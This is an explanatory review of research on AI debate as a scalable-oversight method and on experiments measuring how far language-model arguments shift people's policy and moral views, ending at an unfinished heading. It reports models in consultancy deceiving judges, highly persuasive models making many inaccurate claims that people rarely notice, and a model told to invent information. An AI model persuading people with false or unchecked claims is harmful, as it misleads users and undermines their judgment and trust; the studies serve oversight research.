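# Language model persuasion and debate experiments on moral and policy questions

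## Two kinds of experiment, and what an answer key does in them

Current language models will write an argument for almost any position on request, and researchers study these arguments with two kinds of experiment. In a persuasion experiment, people read a model's argument or discuss the issue with the model, and researchers measure how much their opinions shift. In an AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks one. Researchers have used both on moral and policy questions, which have no agreed answer key.

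Persuasion experiments come from political science and psychology, while AI debate comes from AI safety research. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check without help.

### Debate as a way of training AI

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This requires people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for cases where people cannot judge the answers themselves.

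Two agents play a zero-sum game in which they see the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks as the winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information.

In the paper's worked example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of argument, chosen by two opponents who are each trying to win, rather than every consideration about the two destinations. If both play well, that line is evidence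 about the whole tree of possible arguments, much as a single game between strong Go players is evidence about their opening moves.

The judge's verdict is the training signal, so each agent learns to raise its probability of winning. Both agents can be copies of one model, in which case each agent's opponent improves as it does. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

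All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an agent that opens with a falsehood should lose to one that exposes it. Both agents should then tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

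They also offered a mathematical analogy. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that returns "true" or "false". Alone, $H$ can settle only easy questions. Suppose instead that Alice makes a statement $x$ about the question $q$ and Bob makes a reply $y$. Under perfect play Alice wins exactly when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, when some statement of hers survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A weak judge can therefore referee much stronger players, at least on paper. The theorem assumes perfect play, a judge that applies its rule without error, and a question that has a right answer.

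The first test used images of handwritten digits rather than language. A program that saw only six pixels of each image identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, each having committed in advance to a digit, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images.

Irving and colleagues had doubts about people as judges. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a reader could easily accept that debate works for telling cat photos from dog photos while doubting that it works for hard moral questions. The researchers asked whether argument would move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". Calling those sentiments wrong assumes that somebody knows which ones are. Even the holiday question has no factual answer in the ordinary sense, since the best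 destination is the one the judge would prefer after hearing everything relevant. So the proposal included questions of preference from the start, but most of the experiments that followed used only questions with an answer key, a set of correct answers that the experimenters know and can use to score the verdicts.

### Consultancy, and the first results

An experiment needs a condition with only one debater to show whether a second adds anything. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced such a condition, called consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues for an answer that is correct half the time, and the judge may question the expert before deciding. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert also rates the output of one expert who may be unreliable. If the raters cannot tell true answers from ones that only sound true, training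 will reward the ones that sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary chatbot user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also in a consultancy.

The first experiments with answer keys found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds with a long story and found that reading opposing arguments did not improve their answers. The same team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either. Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge and recruited skilled human debaters, many from a university debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, but with GPT-4 as the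 expert there was no detectable difference (78% and 80%). Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear gain with model debaters: human judges reached 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help, and model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answer only where the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Later results are mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a gain over consultancy for three of five pairings of models and none for the other two. *Humans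 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a benefit for humans but not for weaker models.

How much a win over consultancy proves depends on the consultant. Let $h$ be the share of cases in which the judge accepts the answer of a consultant who argues for the correct side, and $d$ the share in which the judge accepts the answer of one who argues for the wrong side. With the sides split evenly,

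$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - d).$$

In assigned consultancy, a judge who believes everything has $h = d = 1$ and scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and if it chooses correctly nine times in ten, the same judge scores 90%. Kenton and colleagues therefore call assigned consultancy a probably weak baseline. They also ran open consultancy, and their judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Compared with open consultancy, judges in an open form of debate did slightly worse when the debater had chosen correctly and much better when it had not. This result favours debate, though the judges were models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says its team knew of no published test, as of July 2025, in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier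 model.

Some of debate's advantage may also come from the judge hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) included a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither advocate responds to the other. On easier questions, judges scored 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate, against 73.5% with a single consultant. On hard questions the gap was wider, with judges scoring 62.0% with double consultancy and 65.7% with debate.

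### How a persuasion experiment works

A persuasion experiment has the logic of a drug trial. The researchers choose an issue, say whether the government should raise the tax on fuel, and recruit a sample of people. A random draw puts each person into one of two groups. One group reads an argument for the tax. The other, the control group, reads nothing, or a text on an unrelated subject. Everyone then marks a position on the same attitude scale, for instance from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The persuasive effect is the difference between the two averages:

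$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{argument}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}.$$

If the readers average 54 and the control group 48, the effect is 6 points. Other groups can read an argument by a human writer, or one for the opposite side, so that the researchers can compare the effects.

Random assignment gives the groups the same prior attitudes (what people believed or favoured beforehand), ages and politics on average, so a gap too large to be chance points to the argument. Without it, comparing people who read an article in favour of a fuel tax with people who didn't would mix the article's influence with prior attitudes, because the readers probably liked the idea already. Many researchers also ask for people's views at the outset, which makes the estimate more precise. The average can still hide how individuals responded. An average shift of six points may mean that everybody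 shifted slightly or that a few people changed sides, and the average can be zero even when people moved in opposite directions.

### Movement, and movement towards the truth

That subtraction doesn't take truth into account, so a sound argument and a fraudulent one that each move readers by 6 points get the same score. A debate experiment with an answer key gives credit only when the judge reaches the correct answer.

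The two ways of scoring can give opposite results for the same session. In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, human experts arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. A persuasion researcher would count those sessions as successes for the expert, but scored against the answer key, they are errors by the judge.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the two results. Computing this win rate doesn't require an answer key. They then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating many candidate arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive models led to more accurate judges in debates but less accurate judges in consultancies.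 Without an answer key, the experimenters would have seen persuasiveness rise in both settings but could not have known that accuracy rose in one and fell in the other.

The key also makes it possible to measure calibration, the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities and scored them by

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

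where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. Honest reporting maximises a judge's expected score under this rule. Take the key away and there is no $p$ to enter.

Even with an answer key, experimenters need to know where judges started, because a judge who already knew the answer will look well supervised. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* therefore compares answers before and after the exchange. In its consultancy condition, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. Michael and colleagues dealt with the problem by using obscure science fiction, and in 91% of their debates the judge's starting confidence was between 45% and 55%. They acknowledge that their results therefore do not cover judges with strong prior opinions, or political and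 ethical questions.

### Four kinds of question

Experiments with an answer key ask about settled facts. One question in Parrish and colleagues' dataset asks what shows the humility of Si, a space pilot in a short story. The correct option is that he does not realise a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity, and the incorrect one is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. Even for such questions, the key only records what somebody marked as correct. Debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment rated about one in ten of the marked answers completely arguable. The judges had to work out which answer the question writer had in mind. Michael and colleagues note that resolving an ambiguous question for a real user would depend on the user's own situation, values and goals.

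Other factual questions have an answer key that part of the public rejects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited some judges with mainstream views and some with sceptical ones. With this design, experimenters can still measure accuracy, and they can also see whether it depends on the judge's initial beliefs.

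A policy choice such as the fuel tax involves both kinds of question. How much the tax would reduce driving is a factual question, and researchers can check an argument's claims about it. Whether the reduction is worth the cost to people who live far from a bus stop is a value judgment, and two voters who agree on every forecast could still vote differently. An experiment can measure how their views shifted and which debater won, but it cannot determine whether their votes were correct.

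People can agree on all the facts of a moral dilemma, such as whether to break the law to keep a promise, and still disagree about the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on questions of this type in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, and they state that judge accuracy cannot be computed for them. They used win rate instead, and also measured each model's stance, which is the answer it gives consistently when asked directly. They asked each model every question five times, then in paraphrase, and kept only the 145 of 300 scenarios on which every model was consistent. Knowing a model's stance lets researchers test whether it argues better for the side it favours, but the stance cannot replace an answer key because a model can be consistently wrong.

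| Kind of question | Example | Persuasive effect, win rate | Accuracy, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | What shows that Si is humble? | Yes | Yes |
| Disputed fact with a key | Is this claim about COVID-19 true? | Yes | Yes, against a key that some judges reject |
| Policy choice | Should the government raise the tax on fuel? | Yes | Only for factual claims within the arguments |
| Moral dilemma | Should a person break the law to keep a promise? | Yes | No |

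Researchers can also record a neutrality rate for any of the four, which is the share of cases in which a model declares a tie or declines to take a side. The question about Si has a correct answer, so a tie means that the model missed it. On the question about the promise, a tie might be evasion or good judgment, and researchers can't tell which from the rate alone.

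## How far AI arguments move opinions on policy

A short message from a language model typically moves opinion on a policy by a few points on a 0 to 100 scale, and a conversation with a recent model often moves it by about ten. In text conversations, models have been more persuasive than people, including champion debaters, though an earlier model was only about as persuasive as campaign videos. Most of the effect fades within months.

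### Static messages

The simplest experiments use a static message, which participants read but cannot answer. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. In the first two, one group read a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, another read one by a member of the public, and a control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

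The models' messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. Lay writers' messages raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points, and the differences between models and people were small enough to be due to chance. The third experiment had no human writers and found an effect of 3.2 points across four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave. About 94% of the people who read a model's message assumed that a human had written it, but they rated its author as better informed, more logical and less reliant on stories than the lay writers.

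These effects are small, but so are those of most political messages by people. Lay writers are also easy to beat, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

### Conversations

In a conversation, a model can respond to a person's particular objections. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes on propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The platform assigned each participant a side at random, regardless of their own view. In half of the conditions, the opponent, human or GPT-4, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and could use this information to tailor its arguments.

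Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Compared with ordinary debates between two people, debating GPT-4 when it had participants' personal details raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). This is equivalent to personalised GPT-4 being the more persuasive debater in 64.4% of the cases where it and a human were not equally persuasive (1.81/2.81). Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could easily have been chance.

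Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant gap between the two versions of GPT-4 and credited it to the personal details, but they had made a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap is no longer significant (P = 0.07) and advises caution about attributing the advantage to personalisation alone.

The experiment also had no group that skipped the debate, so it compares persuaders with each other and doesn't measure a persuasive effect as defined earlier. Participants argued a side themselves, and in every condition except personalised GPT-4 they tended to finish closer to the side they had defended. GPT-4 had to counter this tendency and was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage.

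Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, without assigning the participants sides. The model tried to persuade each participant of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants had to complete two exchanges to be paid and could continue to ten. They averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes. The average effect on opinions across all conditions was 9.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

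With so many participants, the researchers could estimate what each ingredient contributed.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Later release of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
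| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than static messages, which implies roughly 7 points for the static messages and 10 for the conversations. However, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial US issues.

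The two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size and differed only in post-training, the stage at which a developer adjusts a model that has already learned to predict text. Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training, teaching one model to predict from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion would move. A second model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to move them most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August release of GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive options they tested would move people by 15.9 points. Personal information added little, which fits the corrected version of Salvi and colleagues' result better than the original.

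### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a human persuader or a model, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A control group discussed a non-political topic with ChatGPT-4o. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

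| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect, in points | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | A four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours of research and 8 of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

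The humans had several advantages. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The median canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations. The debaters voted on which policies to use, choosing positions they expected to argue well, and the other groups argued the same positions. Each group except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the models.

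Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, because averages could hide a few people who beat the models. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the models.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its prompt, and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. At any point in those transcripts they could also look up what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their gain of 1.0 point in persuasiveness could have been chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5). Measured against the models in the same experiment, their deficit went from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The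 table's figure of 4.6 before coaching comes from a different statistical estimate.)

The models' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6) when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. The chat interface may also have put the debaters at a disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer.

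The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Claude was prompted to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated larger amounts. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment than signing up for a monthly donation, and the canvassers might have done better in person.

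### From points to people

A campaign wants to know how many people it has won over, and an average shift in points doesn't settle that. Suppose 1,000 people mark their support for a fuel tax on a 0 to 100 scale, and an argument moves every one of them up by exactly 10 points. The people who cross the midpoint are those who started between 40 and 50. In general, if $F(x)$ is the share of people at or below $x$ beforehand and everyone moves up by $\delta$ points,

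$$\text{share crossing} = F(50) - F(50 - \delta).$$

If starting positions are normally distributed with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20, then $F(50) = 0.599$ and $F(40) = 0.401$. About 197 in 1,000 people cross 50, and support rises from 40% to 60%.

Now suppose that opinion is polarised, with 450 people starting between 10 and 30, 450 between 70 and 90, and the remaining 100 spread evenly from 40 to 60. The same 10-point shift moves only 50 people across the midpoint.

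Both calculations assume that everyone moves equally, which is unlikely. If 500 people who already favour the tax each move 20 points further in favour and nobody else moves, the average shift is still 10 points, but nobody crosses the midpoint. If instead 200 opponents move from 20 to 70 and nobody else moves, the average shift is also 10 points, but all 200 cross. A crossing can also reflect very little change in opinion, as when someone moves from 49 to 51.

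In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who had opposed a position supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on which group of humans they talked to.

### Why models tied with campaign videos and later beat them

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used videos as the human baseline in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, because campaigns mostly persuade people with advertisements. In their first experiment, with 5,198 participants, some people discussed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that they should. The chatbot raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video by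 0.35.

The second experiment, with 5,267 participants, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on tuition, the minimum wage, and which restrooms transgender people may use. The chatbot and the advertisements won over nearly the same share of people. The advertisements moved opinions 0.06 points further on the five-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.018).

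Newer models did better in a similar experiment reported by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The experiment, run in August 2025 with 12,988 people, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On tuition, the models raised the share of supporters by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the models raised it by 13.6 points and an advertisement by 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank. The researchers instead took the advertisement's effect from the earlier experiment and reweighted it to match the new participants. In a further experiment in November, with 6,157 people and no advertisements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini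 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8).

These results look less contradictory given what the models were compared with. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, the human effects ranged from 4.7 points for random laypeople to 9.7 for coached champions, so a model of middling ability could beat the first group and lose to the second. The teacher's video was also a strong comparison, since Chen and colleagues had picked it for its large effect in earlier research.

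The conversations also differed in length and in how the chatbot was prompted. In the 2025 experiments with videos, the chatbot typically wrote under 300 words per conversation. In the 2026 follow-up it wrote 614 in one experiment and 757 in the other. The models that beat the debaters wrote nearly 300 words per reply, or roughly 1,900 per conversation. The earlier prompts told Claude to use simple language, listen, show vulnerability and build rapport, following the methods of door-to-door canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues tried a canvassing prompt in their 2025 experiments, and it did worse than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

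Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the improvement to more capable models. They may be right, but the prompts and the length of the conversations also changed, so comparing the two sets of experiments does not isolate the effect of the model. Comparisons within a single experiment isolate it better because participants got their model at random. In one such comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for in-state tuition by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 raised it by 18.8.

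The effect also varies by issue. Across the ten UK policies, the models were 3.0 to 9.6 points more persuasive than humans. In the August 2025 experiment, the models changed opinions on tuition more than on the minimum wage, though the political direction of the arguments may explain part of that difference.

All of these experiments used paid participants. A real campaign must first get voters to talk to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 by conventional methods, but that conventional methods are currently much easier to use on a large scale.

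### The quantity of information

Hackenburg and colleagues proposed in 2025 that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. They randomly assigned models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most successful, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be persuasive. Recasting the issue in moral terms that appeal to the listener did worse than the bare instruction. The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and across all the experimental conditions the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect.

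The 2026 experiments with expert persuaders fit this account. Models made about 37 claims per conversation when they could write freely and about 12 when held to human length and speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted the size of the persuasive effect ($R^2 = 0.89$). After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they no longer detected a difference in persuasiveness between models and humans.

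The experiment did not, however, vary the number of claims on its own. Slowing the models down also changed the length of their replies and the wait between them, and participants enjoyed those conversations less and learned less from them. The slowed models also only tied with the coached debaters, when they should have won if the number of claims alone determined persuasion. If 1.6 extra claims per conversation were a 54% increase for the debaters, they made between four and five, compared with the models' 12.

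Chen, Kalla and Le's results are harder to reconcile with the idea. In August 2025 they used the same information prompt and found no overall benefit, and an information prompt in their November experiment had no overall benefit either. Supplying more information seems to make some models more persuasive and others less. In November, the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Using named sources and numbers had no detectable relation to how far people moved, while calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, had the strongest. The causation could be reversed, since a chatbot may suggest a petition to someone who is already being persuaded. The ratings also measured how prominent the sources were, not how many claims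 the chatbot made, so the two teams were not measuring quite the same thing.

When including more claims does make an argument more persuasive, it may be because each claim adds a little. A longer list is also more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, which would work just as well if some of them were false.

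### The cost in accuracy

Many of the models' claims were false. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with a model that could search the web, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was higher. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the study, made accurate claims 62% of the time when prompted to provide information and 78% of the time with other prompts. Its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 release. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

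The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it did not become more persuasive. The errors seem more likely to be a by-product of making so many claims.

People are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the other person's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. The models varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. In a separate set of experiments on elections, inaccuracies appeared even when models were explicitly told to be truthful, according to two commentators quoted in Nature Asia (2025).

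Khan and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in consultancy, where more persuasive models made judges less accurate.

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the experiment with the teacher's video, Chen and colleagues found that about 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, and about the same proportion of the video's effect.

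The longest follow-up was in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the 2026 experiments again, a median of ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the bell curve used above, a shift of 1.9 points would leave about 37 people in 1,000 on the other side of the midpoint. When participants in the donation experiment were offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to Claude gave no more than the control group did, within the margin of error.

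The researchers had not published a plan for the follow-up in advance (preregistered it). Even so, an effect that lasts most of a year is hard to explain as participants telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought that opinions might revert faster after the models' long, rapid messages, which leave little time to think of objections, but the share of the effect that remained was at least as large for the models as for the humans. People have many conversations with chatbots, and researchers do not yet know whether repetition would sustain the effect or increase it.

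## How far AI arguments move moral judgments

Suppose a woman thinks her brother was wrong to tell their dying father that the family shop was doing well. An argument might change her judgment of that lie. It might change a principle she holds, such as that kindness never justifies lying. Or it might change her conduct, so that she tells a comforting lie herself next time. Any of these can change without the others. She might excuse her brother as a special case but keep the principle, or give up the principle and still be unable to lie.

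Most experiments on models and moral questions measure people's verdicts. One comes close to measuring their principles, but none of those below measures how they act. The earlier experiment in which people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to Claude comes closest to that.

### Advice on the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

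In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether a chatbot's advice changes people's moral judgments. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three of each and recruited 1,851 US residents. Each person read one version of the dilemma and one of the answers, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor, and then gave a verdict.

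The advice changed verdicts on both versions of the dilemma, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same researchers report that 63% of people said it was right to push the stranger when ChatGPT advised the sacrifice, compared with 25% when it advised against it. When the researchers attributed the advice to a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%.

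80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without the advice. They may be right. If 44% of people would have approved of pushing the stranger without advice, ChatGPT's advice changed about one verdict in five, whichever side it took, and the other four in five people were correct that it hadn't affected them. The verdicts participants said they would have given without the advice are better evidence that they misjudged its influence. These verdicts still leaned towards the advice they had read, and in three of four comparisons they leaned no less than the actual verdicts. Participants also thought other people were easier to influence, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than others.

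The 44% is only an illustration, because the experiment had no group without advice. The 38-point gap therefore combines the advice's effects in both directions. The analysis also covered only the 767 people (41%) who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues had planned this exclusion in advance, but people who remember advice probably paid the most attention to it, so the effect on a typical reader may well be smaller.

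These findings come from a very early chatbot. By the time of the follow-up paper, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on two classic dilemmas has since become more utilitarian, meaning that it gives more weight to an act's total consequences. Consistently utilitarian advice could matter more than contradictory advice, whose effects partly cancel out across many users.

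### Whether the reasons matter

People in that experiment might have been responding to ChatGPT's reasons, or just to being told what to do. In the follow-up, run in May 2023 with the same answers, Krügel and colleagues removed the argument from half the transcripts, leaving only the recommendation. They analysed the verdicts of 1,269 people on the bridge version.

| Source and form of advice | Approve after advice to push | Approve after advice not to push |
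|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument made no detectable difference.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found much the same with a newer model, GPT-4o, and more ordinary dilemmas. In one, somebody has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider between the selfish option and the altruistic one. In the first experiment, with 189 people, verdicts were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from GPT-4o or from a philosopher with a PhD made no detectable difference.

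In the second experiment, 490 people tried out a chatbot on other problems before it advised them on a dilemma. The researchers had prompted it to give half of them useless advice on those earlier problems. It told one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work, to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance. People rated this version far lower, but there was no sign that its later advice on the dilemma influenced them any less than the other version's did.

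The third experiment gave 663 people selfish advice with plausible reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation without reasons moved verdicts 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and adding plausible reasons had no detectable further effect. Absurd reasons moved verdicts 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough, and that bad reasons can put them off.

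This result may understate the effect of giving reasons. The average shift across the groups with plausible reasons and no reasons was 8.4 points, so people who read plausible reasons probably moved by about 10, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of three points. Many participants could also have thought of the reasons themselves, such as that an extra $100 would be useful. An argument that told people something new might have a larger effect. Still, most of the shift seems to come from the recommendation. If researchers had compared the full advice only with no advice, they would have attributed all 10 points to the argument.

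In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human advisors more than AI ones but still adjusted their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (based on rules and duties). Myers and Everett found that people expect AI advisors to be utilitarian and distrust utilitarian advice, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*.

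### Arguments against a verdict already given

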